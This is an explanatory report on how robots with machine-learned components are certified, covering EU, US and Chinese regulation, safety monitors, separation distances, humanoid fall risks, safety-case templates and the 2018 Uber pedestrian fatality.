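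Robot policies trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, such as the one in Physical Intelligence's coffee-making robot, will probably have to wait longer for this kind of approval. The 2024 concept paper concentrates on models trained on labelled data and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning in a proposed third issue of the paper, open for comment until 12 August. EUROCAE plans a separate report for June 2027 on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning.

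## What does the law require before a robot with a learned component is sold?

For most machinery in the European Union, the manufacturer alone decides whether a machine may be sold, whereas an aviation authority decides whether a learned component may fly. The manufacturer checks the machine against the legal requirements, signs a declaration that the machine meets them and attaches the CE mark. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), keeps this system but makes an exception for some uses of machine learning. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive.

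### Who checks the machine

Annex I of the regulation determines who carries out the conformity assessment. If a product is not in the annex, the manufacturer assesses it alone. For a product in Part B, the manufacturer may do this only if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has recognised as a way of meeting the law. A product in Part A always needs a notified body. The manufacturer can ask it to examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or examine an individual machine.

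Part A has six entries. In the European Parliament's summary, four concern mechanical products such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The other two concern systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. One covers such systems sold separately as safety components, and the other covers machines that have them built in.

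The *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery direct the notified body to assess only the built-in system, not the complete machine. If the warehouse robot's person detector controls the emergency stop, the notified body would examine the detector, while the manufacturer alone would assess the arm, the base and the gripper.

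A category belongs in Part A if it could cause serious harm and at least one further condition holds. These conditions include a record of serious accidents, harmonised standards that do not cover the requirements, and uncertain methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. A category that could cause serious harm can therefore qualify without any accidents. The last two conditions both apply to a learned person detector.

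EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reported in August that no harmonised standards for AI were available under the regulation. A notified body assessing the detector therefore has to apply the general requirements in Annex III directly. One is that errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. Taken literally, this would rule out any detector that ever misses a person. The regulation gives no figure for how rare a miss must be or for the evidence needed to show it, so the assessor has to decide both.

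According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but a product may need a supplementary one for the new requirements on AI. Certificates under the new regulation last five years at most. The rules for substantial modification partly determine whether new weights require a new assessment before a certificate expires.

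### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most learned components have fixed weights once they are in use. On a narrow reading, these components have stopped evolving, so the Part A entries cover only systems that keep learning in service. On a broad reading, the entries cover any safety function whose behaviour comes from training.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes the broad view and includes pre-trained networks and policies frozen after reinforcement learning among the affected systems. It argues that the risk comes from the unpredictability of learned behaviour, which remains after the weights are frozen.

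The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* reaches the same conclusion. Its view matters more in practice because the institute's certification arm is a notified body that will examine such products. The document's working definition covers software that relies on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during operation, such as a safety camera that detects people around robots.

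Both organisations sell assessments, so the broad reading would bring them business. Intertek reports considerable debate among AI practitioners and lawyers but does not name anyone who defends the narrow reading. One reasonable argument for the narrow reading is that the entries already mention machine learning, so "self-evolving" would add nothing if it covered every trained model. Annex III also refers to a machine's "learning phase", during which it might change its own settings, which suggests that the legislators were thinking of machines that learn while in service.

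The main problem with the narrow reading is that legislators would have created a compulsory assessment for products that could hardly ever pass it. Annex III prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules where this could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A detector that rewrote its own weights while people depended on it would rarely comply. The Danish Technological Institute also links the listing to data dependency, opacity and autonomy, and a frozen network can have all three. The broad reading therefore seems more likely to prevail, and a manufacturer would be wise to plan for it.

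Official guidance has not settled the matter. The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that provisional chapters on cybersecurity, restraints such as seat belts, vibration and overhead power lines came out in November 2026. The editorial group had not yet agreed on its draft about AI safety functions. Even the finished guide will not be binding. When the expert group discussed an ambiguity about seat belts in April, member states' representatives warned that courts would follow the legal text.

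### The warehouse robot under both readings

The table shows who would assess each component of the example robot.

| Learned component | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen person detector, built in and controlling the stop | Notified body | Manufacturer alone |
| The same detector, sold separately as a safety component | Notified body | Notified body, until harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
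| Person detector that controls the stop and keeps learning in service | Notified body | Notified body |
| Frozen grasping policy, with a certified scanner controlling the stop | Manufacturer alone | Manufacturer alone |

The separately sold detector needs a notified body even on the narrow reading because Part B includes protective devices that detect people. A manufacturer can assess a Part B product itself only if suitable standards exist, and there are none yet for AI. The narrow reading therefore has the odd result that a robot maker who trained an identical detector and built it into a robot would not need a notified body.

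The result for the grasping policy is the same on both readings. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure for eliminating or reducing a risk, and the policy picks up goods. The scanner protects people, but it uses no machine learning. The manufacturer can therefore sell the robot without involving a notified body for the policy, even if the robot learned all its manipulation skills from data. This gives the manufacturer a strong legal incentive, in addition to the technical one, to keep the learned component out of the safety function. The manufacturer loses this advantage if it lets the person detector override the scanner.

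The manufacturer still has to meet Annex III, which also uses the disputed term. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A conventional limit on the arm's reach can enforce the movement space, but the task is harder to enforce when a policy accepts any spoken instruction. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators, in an understandable way, what it is going to do and why. A policy that converts images directly into motor commands may have no plan to communicate.

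Annex III also requires the manufacturer to enable a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale and to keep it available for five years. If software with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the machine must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. If the software is a detector, these records could help investigators find out what the camera saw before an accident.

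### The AI Act and the change of July 2026

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. A robot with a learned emergency stop would have come under both this law and the Machinery Regulation.

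The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed this arrangement before the high-risk requirements took effect by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. This annex, which is separate from the Machinery Regulation's own Annex I, lists product laws. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the requirements have to enter through the product law.

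The Commission now has to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

In the meantime, a manufacturer can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI unless there is evidence that it does not. This is of limited use so far because the standards are late, which legislators gave as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and because most of the AI requirements have yet to enter Annex III. According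 to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the plans also include a separate request to the standards bodies for AI in machinery.

### What counts as a safety component

The July regulation also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property, but it now fulfils a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Legislators explained that this leaves out systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance.

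A grasping policy is automation, so it has no safety function under this definition. It could still qualify as a safety component if its failure creates danger, because legislators kept that test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the revision, give an example of each route. A vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop is a safety component because of its purpose. A farm system that decides where to spray chemicals may be one because it might spray someone nearby.

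A policy that could swing the arm into a worker looks similar to the sprayer. The certified scanner weakens the comparison, because the Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility that a failure would endanger someone. To rely on the scanner, a manufacturer would have to show that it stops the arm in time whatever the policy does, even when a worker leans over its beam from the side.

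A policy that is a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment. The Commission's draft treats products in both parts of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I as meeting this condition, even where a Part B manufacturer may use standards and assess the product without a third party. A robot outside that annex does not meet the condition.

The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore affects both whether a notified body must do an assessment and whether the AI requirements due in 2028 apply. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector built into the warehouse robot would be subject to neither, even though it is a safety component under the AI Act.

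### Fewer duplicate rules, and a possible gap

The argument for moving machinery to Section B is that one robot should not have to go through two procedures. EUROGIP describes a manufacturer who might have had to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine, including that component, under the Machinery Regulation. The duplicate paperwork would mostly burden smaller companies without making the detector better at finding people.

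It is unclear how much duplication there would have been. The European Commission said in its draft guidelines that manufacturers could already meet both laws within a single compliance framework. The notified bodies had also agreed that a machinery body could check the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body under that law, if it met conditions on competence and independence, so one organisation could have done the checks for both laws. The move also leaves the two laws partly linked, because the AI Act's definition still determines which machine components are high-risk.

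For about 18 months from January 2027, notified bodies will assess learned safety components against the general requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, without the detailed AI requirements. The regulation that delayed those detailed requirements also postponed the high-risk rules for other products to August 2028. Under the original timetable, all of the AI Act's rules would have applied by August 2027.

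The content of the delegated acts is the more serious uncertainty. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but EUROGIP points out that their effect will depend on what they contain. If the Commission is late, or if Parliament or the Council blocks a draft, the AI Act's technical requirements will not apply to machinery in the meantime. Makers of learned safety components also have to design products now for requirements that nobody has written.

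### The United States: duties after the sale

No US federal agency has to approve an industrial robot before its manufacturer sells it. The main legal duty falls on the employer who uses the robot. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this duty and general rules on guarding machines, but it has no standard specifically for robots. It does require a recognised laboratory to approve much of the electrical equipment used at work. That check mainly covers fire and electric shock, and would not normally reveal that a detector misses crouching workers.

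Technical requirements in the United States come mostly from voluntary standards. ANSI/A3 R15.06 is the American version of ISO 10218, and R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. A manufacturer can ignore them, but a large customer may write them into the contract, and a lawyer may bring them up after an accident. If the customer insists on PL d for the stop function, the maker of a learned detector faces the same lack of evidence as in Europe. However, the customer can waive this requirement, which a manufacturer cannot do with a legal requirement in Europe.

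Road vehicles are also sold without federal approval. The manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which developed around equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test vehicles afterwards and order a recall. Some states add their own controls. California, for example, requires permits before driverless cars can carry passengers.

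This approach lets a company deploy a fleet sooner and collect the operating hours it needs as evidence, but the people working beside the first robots bear the risk until it has that evidence.

### China's standards for humanoids

China introduced its first national system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI at the end of February 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped develop it under a technical committee of the industry ministry. The system has six parts: common foundations, "brain-like" and intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

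The part on computing covers how data is handled throughout its life cycle and how models are trained and deployed. It therefore directly addresses how a learned component is developed, as the European delegated acts are supposed to do by 2028. The part on applications covers the development, operation and maintenance of humanoids.

The report does not make clear whether manufacturers must follow the standards before they sell a robot. Some Chinese national standards are mandatory and others only recommended, so a national system does not imply an approval procedure. 24 Chasa also reports that the standards are expected to encourage the industry's growth, and common specifications for limbs and components may help manufacturers more than safety assessors. A compulsory check would be a large undertaking, since by the ministry's count more than 140 Chinese manufacturers presented over 330 humanoid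 models in 2025.

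## How are robots certified while the learned part is not?

Manufacturers usually get a robot certified by keeping the learned component, such as a grasping policy, outside the safety functions. A test house then examines the safety-rated monitor that limits the robot, rather than the policy. In the European Union, this also means that the manufacturer does not need a notified body to assess the policy. The approach works well for arms and wheeled bases, which rarely hurt anyone once they stop, but less well for humanoids, which fall over without power.

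### From the scanner to the brakes

The warehouse robot's scanner compares each distance it measures with a zone an engineer programmed. If something is inside the zone for a few sweeps in a row, the scanner switches off its two output signals, and a safety controller (a small certified computer) stops the motors. The outputs are on only while the zone is clear, so a cut cable also stops the robot.

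Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and mechanical brakes hold the arm. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the machine, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on while the machine stands still.

The robot's certification does not rely on the grasping policy. The safety controller can overrule the policy, so an assessor can assume that it sends the worst possible command at the worst possible moment. A monitor can also enforce limits on speed, reach or force, which conventional sensors can measure.

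Control engineers call the general form of this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple verified controller, and a switch that gives control to the simple one when danger is near. In the warehouse robot, the policy is the complex controller, and the simple controller only brakes.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose the robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 1 m/s and brakes at a steady 3.3 m/s². It needs v²/2a, or 0.15 metres, to stop. If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres between checks, so the switch has to act at 0.25 metres, even if the policy was about to turn away. Engineers have to verify the switch, the brakes and this calculation, but not the policy, whatever the policy's size.

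### What a slower reaction costs

Unlike walls, people walk towards robots. Under ISO 10218:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots, a robot can work without a fence if it stops before a person gets too close. The required gap is the protective separation distance:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + A

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the reaction time of the sensor and controller, T_s is the stopping time, and B is the braking distance. A covers measurement errors and how far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it.

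The table uses example values: a person at 1.6 m/s, a robot at 1 m/s, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a braking distance of 0.15 metres and allowances of 0.3 metres. A designer would have to measure the braking figures on the actual robot.

| Part of the distance | 0.1 s reaction | 0.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
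| Robot brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 2.23 m |

A camera-based detector could plausibly take half a second to react. If it waits for twelve images at 30 images a second before it confirms that a person is present, the wait alone takes 0.4 seconds.

If the robot were a single point, the extra metre would enlarge the zone around it from 4.4 to 15.6 square metres. With the robot in the middle of a four-metre aisle, a worker can squeeze past the smaller zone, but the larger one reaches the shelves on both sides.

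The robot also stops more with the larger zone, because people walking at random enter it 1.9 times as often and stay in it 1.9 times as long. With one person per 100 square metres, the robot would stand still about 4% of the time with the smaller zone and 14% with the larger one, not counting restart time.

Slowing to 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes and a 0.1-second reaction, shortens the distance from 1.19 to 0.79 metres. The uncertified person detector can therefore help by slowing the robot early. The safety controller measures the speed independently and switches the scanner to a smaller zone. If the detector misses the person, the robot arrives at full speed with the larger zone still active, and the scanner stops it as usual.

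### Which parts have certificates

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes the MR-1 as the first fenceless high-speed industrial arm to be certified to these standards. SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of a large testing company, certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm has 47 safety functions, and Mantis Robotics says that all its safety features reach performance level d (PL d). A built-in system measures the distance to moving objects, and the arm adjusts its speed accordingly.

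The company credits "Physical AI" with making the arm fast and safe, but does not say whether the certified functions include a learned component. Its description suggests that they may not, because measuring the distance to an object requires no training and the system reacts to objects in general. In that case, the certified part is like the warehouse robot's scanner, but built into the arm. The arm reaches 0.9 metres and can move at up to 10 m/s. At that speed, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, it would travel a metre before it began to brake, so it can only use its top speed when nobody is near.

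At least one company claims to have a certified learned person detector. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced SIL 1 certification for an AI camera sensor that stops a machine when someone enters a danger zone. SIL 1 allows ten times as many dangerous failures as PL d, so the sensor could not take over the warehouse robot's emergency stop by itself. A buyer would also want to know whether the assessors examined how often the network misses people, or mainly the hardware and the development process. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, is more cautious, stating in a white paper on person detection that technical and legal problems still keep AI perception out of safety-critical settings.

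Conventional sensors are improving too. An ordinary laser scanner misses anything above or below its beam, such as the head of a worker leaning over it. Sonair makes a 3D ultrasonic sensor that checks the space around a robot independently of its cameras and AI. According to Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, it has SIL 2 and PL d certification. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a camera from the sensor maker Sick that measures distance in three dimensions and is certified to PL c. Such sensors cover more of the body than a flat beam, but the robot may still stop for a pallet as well as for a person.

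Needless stops are a strong commercial reason to bring learned perception into the safety function. The chip maker NVIDIA describes an autonomous forklift that crawls or halts inside a trailer because its sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles. In NVIDIA's design, an AI system tracks people using cameras in the building. While the forklift is inside the trailer and no one is in the loading area, a control program switches off the forklift's own safety system. It switches the system back on when someone enters the area, or when another program detects that the images are unreliable, for example because a light has failed.

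The control program runs on an isolated safety processor, but the isolation does not correct a wrong input. If the network misses a worker in good light, the processor will work correctly and still leave the forklift's safety system off. According to NVIDIA, the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept, but inspecting a concept does not certify a finished forklift. The network here helps protect people, so it has to meet the requirements that the usual design avoids.

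### Safe-ROS and the limits of a proof

A small enough safety rule can be proved mathematically. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. The robot runs on ROS, a widely used framework for connecting robot software. Its navigation program plans routes from noisy sensor data and sometimes gets them wrong. A separate safety program follows a single rule, which is to stop if an obstacle is within five centimetres.

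A third program sits between the navigation and the wheels. It normally passes on the speed commands, but when the safety program signals a stop, it sends a speed of zero instead. Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to prove this property of the safety program:

always (too close → eventually stopped)

They also proved that a model of the program in the middle sends zero whenever it has received a stop signal, and otherwise leaves the commands unchanged. In simulation, the safety program intervened repeatedly, even after they adjusted the route planner to keep the robot farther from obstacles. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time.

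The proof does not guarantee that the robot will stop in time to prevent a collision. The model checker cannot handle explicit times, so "eventually" sets no deadline, and a robot that stopped an hour after hitting someone would satisfy the formula. The formula also refers only to what the program has registered. If the lidar misses an obstacle, "too close" never becomes true, and the proof does not cover the collision.

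The navigation and safety programs shared the lidar and the computer, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues describe this as a compromise for a prototype and intend to separate them. The five-centimetre threshold is also short. With the brakes and 0.1-second reaction time from the earlier example, a robot driving faster than 0.33 m/s would hit the obstacle before stopping.

The design allows the monitor to supervise neural networks, but the demonstration used conventional navigation, so it supports the general idea of a verified monitor without testing it on a learned policy. Benjumea and colleagues also warn that stopping does not guarantee safety, since the robot might stop next to a hazard.

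### When stopping makes a robot fall

In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid can fall and crush someone if it loses power.

Agility Robotics' new humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A stiff post of that height, starting from a five-degree lean, would take about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor, and its top would land at about 7 m/s. Using the fall time as the stopping time and the robot's height as the braking distance increases the separation distance from 1.19 metres to nearly 4.5 metres. A real humanoid has joints and would fall differently, but the estimate shows why a zone designed for a wheeled base is too small.

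Agility Robotics added a safety controller outside earlier versions of Digit, but the robot fell when it lost contact with the controller, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a safety controller on board and introduced a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The onboard controller provides safety functions at PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

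A controlled stop depends on the balancing system. A robot that walks at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor has to place a foot about 0.3 metres ahead of that centre to come to rest. The joint sensors, leg motors and balancing software all have to work for that step, so the robot no longer has the simple backup controller that the Simplex architecture relies on. If a learned policy does the balancing, it becomes part of the stop function, and a certificate for the onboard controller covers only part of that function. For the same reason, the Siemens researchers could not calculate a failure rate for their humanoid's emergency stop.

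A controlled stop may also fail if the fault is in a leg. Mint reports that the German company Neura Robotics designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to try to regain its balance and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself rather than topple. The Californian company Dexmate avoids the problem by putting the arms on a wheeled base with the heavy battery at the bottom. For a warehouse with flat floors, a wheeled base seems the better choice until someone shows that legs are worth the extra risk.

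### Hazards that a scanner cannot measure

Some dangers depend on what the robot is holding. If the grasping policy picks up an open box cutter, the scanner's measurements stay the same. ISO 10218 also allows some robots to touch people if the force and pressure stay below certain limits. An engineer may have set those limits for a blunt gripper. At the same force, a blade touching one square millimetre of skin exerts a hundred times the pressure of a gripper touching one square centimetre.

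When a robot is carrying hot liquid, the stop itself can cause the injury. If the example robot brakes from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, the surface of the coffee in an open cup tilts by up to about 19 degrees, enough to raise the coffee by more than a centimetre on one side of a cup eight centimetres wide.

The manufacturer can handle such cases with conventional measures, such as requiring lids on cups, keeping blades off the shelves or enlarging the zone as if the robot always held a knife. These measures are easy to check, but they limit the tasks or the pace of a robot bought for its flexibility. Alternatively, a learned component can recognise the knife and change the limits, but this again makes it part of the safety function. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires safety rules that engineers can write down explicitly, which they consider often feasible at nuclear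 sites but not always elsewhere.

### The humanoid standard and the robots already at work

ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance, so it is not limited to robots that look human.

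The standard is at the committee-draft stage. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's report of a conference talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. DIN says it is also due to become a European standard.

Even when finished, it will leave gaps. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover handling dangerous loads, such as molten metals and acids, so a maker whose humanoid carries hot liquid may need to use another standard. A second part will cover installing these robots for particular jobs.

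For now, manufacturers mostly keep humanoids away from people. Agility says that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robots have logged more than 65,000 hours and work at nine customer sites. According to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde*, Agility also claims that Digit 4 was the first humanoid to pass an independent assessment against US workplace safety requirements on a customer's production line. That result applies to a robot behind barriers, which provide much of the protection.

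The barriers take up space. Claims Journal quotes Agility's chief business officer as saying that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If those figures are in feet, the 150 enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

Previous versions of Digit worked behind walls, which kept the learned detector out of the safety function. Digit 5 is supposed to work without walls, so the detector becomes part of that function. AI algorithms and several sensors detect people nearby, and a separate safety controller makes the robot stop or sit down if someone comes too close. Person detection will run on an NVIDIA safety computer. NVIDIA says its own accredited inspection lab is examining the system before an outside body decides on final certification. Agility also plans to sell the robot in the European Union, where a notified body would have to assess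 the detector under the broad reading of the Machinery Regulation.

According to techAU, early access should begin in the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of that year, several months before ISO 25785-1 is due. The first customers will have to judge the risk of a fall without that standard.

Agility is adding further protection from FORT Robotics, a safety-equipment company. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld device that lets a supervisor stop a robot, along with sensing beyond the robot's own. The device is more useful for stopping a robot that wanders off course than for protecting someone who steps in front of it. If the supervisor takes a second to react, the separation distance in the earlier example grows to 3.5 metres.

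China has set figures early. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A slower robot needs less room to stop, but if it loses power and falls, it hits the floor almost as hard as one walking at full speed.

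## Why does a safe component not make a safe robot?

Most of the certificates that robot makers advertise cover a part, such as a scanner or a safety controller. A component argument is a case that the part meets stated requirements under stated assumptions. Showing that the whole robot is safe for the people around it takes a separate system argument, that the robot's hazards are under control while it works. A component can meet all its requirements and still contribute to an accident if the requirements left something out or another part handled its output badly.

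### The top of each argument

Safety engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram. Claims go in rectangles, strategies for splitting them into smaller claims in parallelograms, evidence in circles, and assumptions in ovals. A reader can follow the arrows from the top claim down to a test report and see which assumptions have no support.

Researchers at the University of York have published GSN templates for both kinds of argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers learned components in six stages, from setting the scope through data and training to deployment. For the warehouse robot's person detector, the top claim would be roughly "the detector satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in lit warehouse aisles". This claim carries an explicit assumption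 that the allocated requirements are correct, which AMLAS leaves to the safety case for the whole system to justify. If the engineers required the detector to find people within two metres but the robot needs three metres to stop, the robot would still hit someone even if the component argument were flawless.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), revised in July, is the template for arguing that a whole system is safe. Its top claim would be "the warehouse robot is sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". The argument then has two parts, one for operation inside the defined context and one for operation outside it.

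For the inside branch, engineers list hazardous scenarios, such as the base running into a worker or the arm knocking a box off a shelf. They write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the robot must behave to keep these scenarios under control, and break it down into requirements for each subsystem. They apply AMLAS when a requirement reaches a learned component. The outside branch covers events such as a power cut that leaves the aisle dark. The engineers have to show that the robot detects the change and responds safely.

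| | Component argument | System argument |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The detector meets its allocated requirements in lit aisles | The robot is sufficiently safe throughout its working life |
| Taken as given | The requirements are correct | Someone has defined "sufficiently safe" |
| Main evidence | Data checks, training records, tests of the detector | Hazard analysis, tests of subsystems and of the whole robot |
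| A change that could defeat it | Workers start wearing reflective jackets | A faster drive motor lengthens the stopping distance |

SACE covers only work done before deployment. It focuses mainly on a single robot, so the added risks of robots working as a team need separate analysis.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products that work without human supervision, also requires a safety case for the whole product. The developer must address every topic in the standard's long lists or explain why it does not apply, and someone independent must assess the result. The standard does not prescribe any particular sensor, algorithm or pass mark. This leaves room for new technology, but the developers of two products with UL 4600 safety cases may have accepted quite different levels of risk.

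A supplier of person detectors often does not know which robot will carry its product. Road-vehicle engineers call a part developed without a specific vehicle in mind a "safety element out of context", a term from ISO 26262. The supplier assumes a set of requirements and conditions, develops the part to meet them, and gives the list to the company that builds the vehicle. That company has to check every assumption against its actual design. If an assumption does not hold, someone has to change the part or the vehicle. For a person detector, the assumptions might be that the camera is 1.5 metres above the floor, the light is at least 100 lux and the robot drives no faster than 1 m/s.

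### One score and very different accident rates

The risk of a collision depends on both how often a robot's detector misses people and whether those misses are correlated. Suppose the detector misses a person in 1% of frames, and the robot hits someone only if the detector misses them in five frames in a row as they approach, which is half a second at ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion per approach. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector sees a person in either all five frames or none, it is one in a hundred.

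Real detectors fall in between. If r is the chance that a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.01 × r⁴. The table shows the effect on a robot that runs day and night, with 20 people approaching it every hour.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Five misses in a row | Average time until it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion approaches | 57,000 years |
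| 10% | 1 in a million | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 | 80 hours |
| 90% | 1 in 150 | 8 hours |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 100 | 5 hours |

To stay within PL d, r would have to be below about 5%, which seems optimistic for frames taken a tenth of a second apart. The formula also gives too low a risk because it assumes that each miss depends only on the one before. If the detector has missed someone four times because she is crouching, it will almost certainly miss her a fifth time.

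A published safety case shows how hard it is to write a requirement that deals with this. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for cars that runs in a simulator. The operating domain was limited to clear daylight, a rural road, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, but the safety case still required 34 documents and other artefacts.

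One of their requirements limits runs of misses. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. This is stricter than another requirement, which allows it to miss 7% of pedestrians at close range. If misses were independent at that rate, only about 96% of sequences would pass. But the sequence requirement doesn't limit misses in the remaining 1% of sequences. The fully correlated detector from the example misses all five frames in 1% of sequences and none in the others, so it would barely pass. The independent detector would also pass.

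The consequences of missing a pedestrian depend on the rest of the car. In the hazard analysis for SMIRK, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated braking for no reason as much harder to control, because the driver could not prevent or correct it. These ratings are reasonable for an assistance system with an attentive driver. In a car whose driver has stopped watching, the same detector would have to meet much stricter requirements, even though its test scores would be identical.

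### The pedestrian who kept changing class

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system's records, published in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), show that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

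| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
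| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. A newly classified bicycle therefore had no history, and the software treated it as stationary or predicted that it would follow its lane. The sensors kept detecting the woman as she crossed, but the software never had enough uninterrupted history to predict her path.

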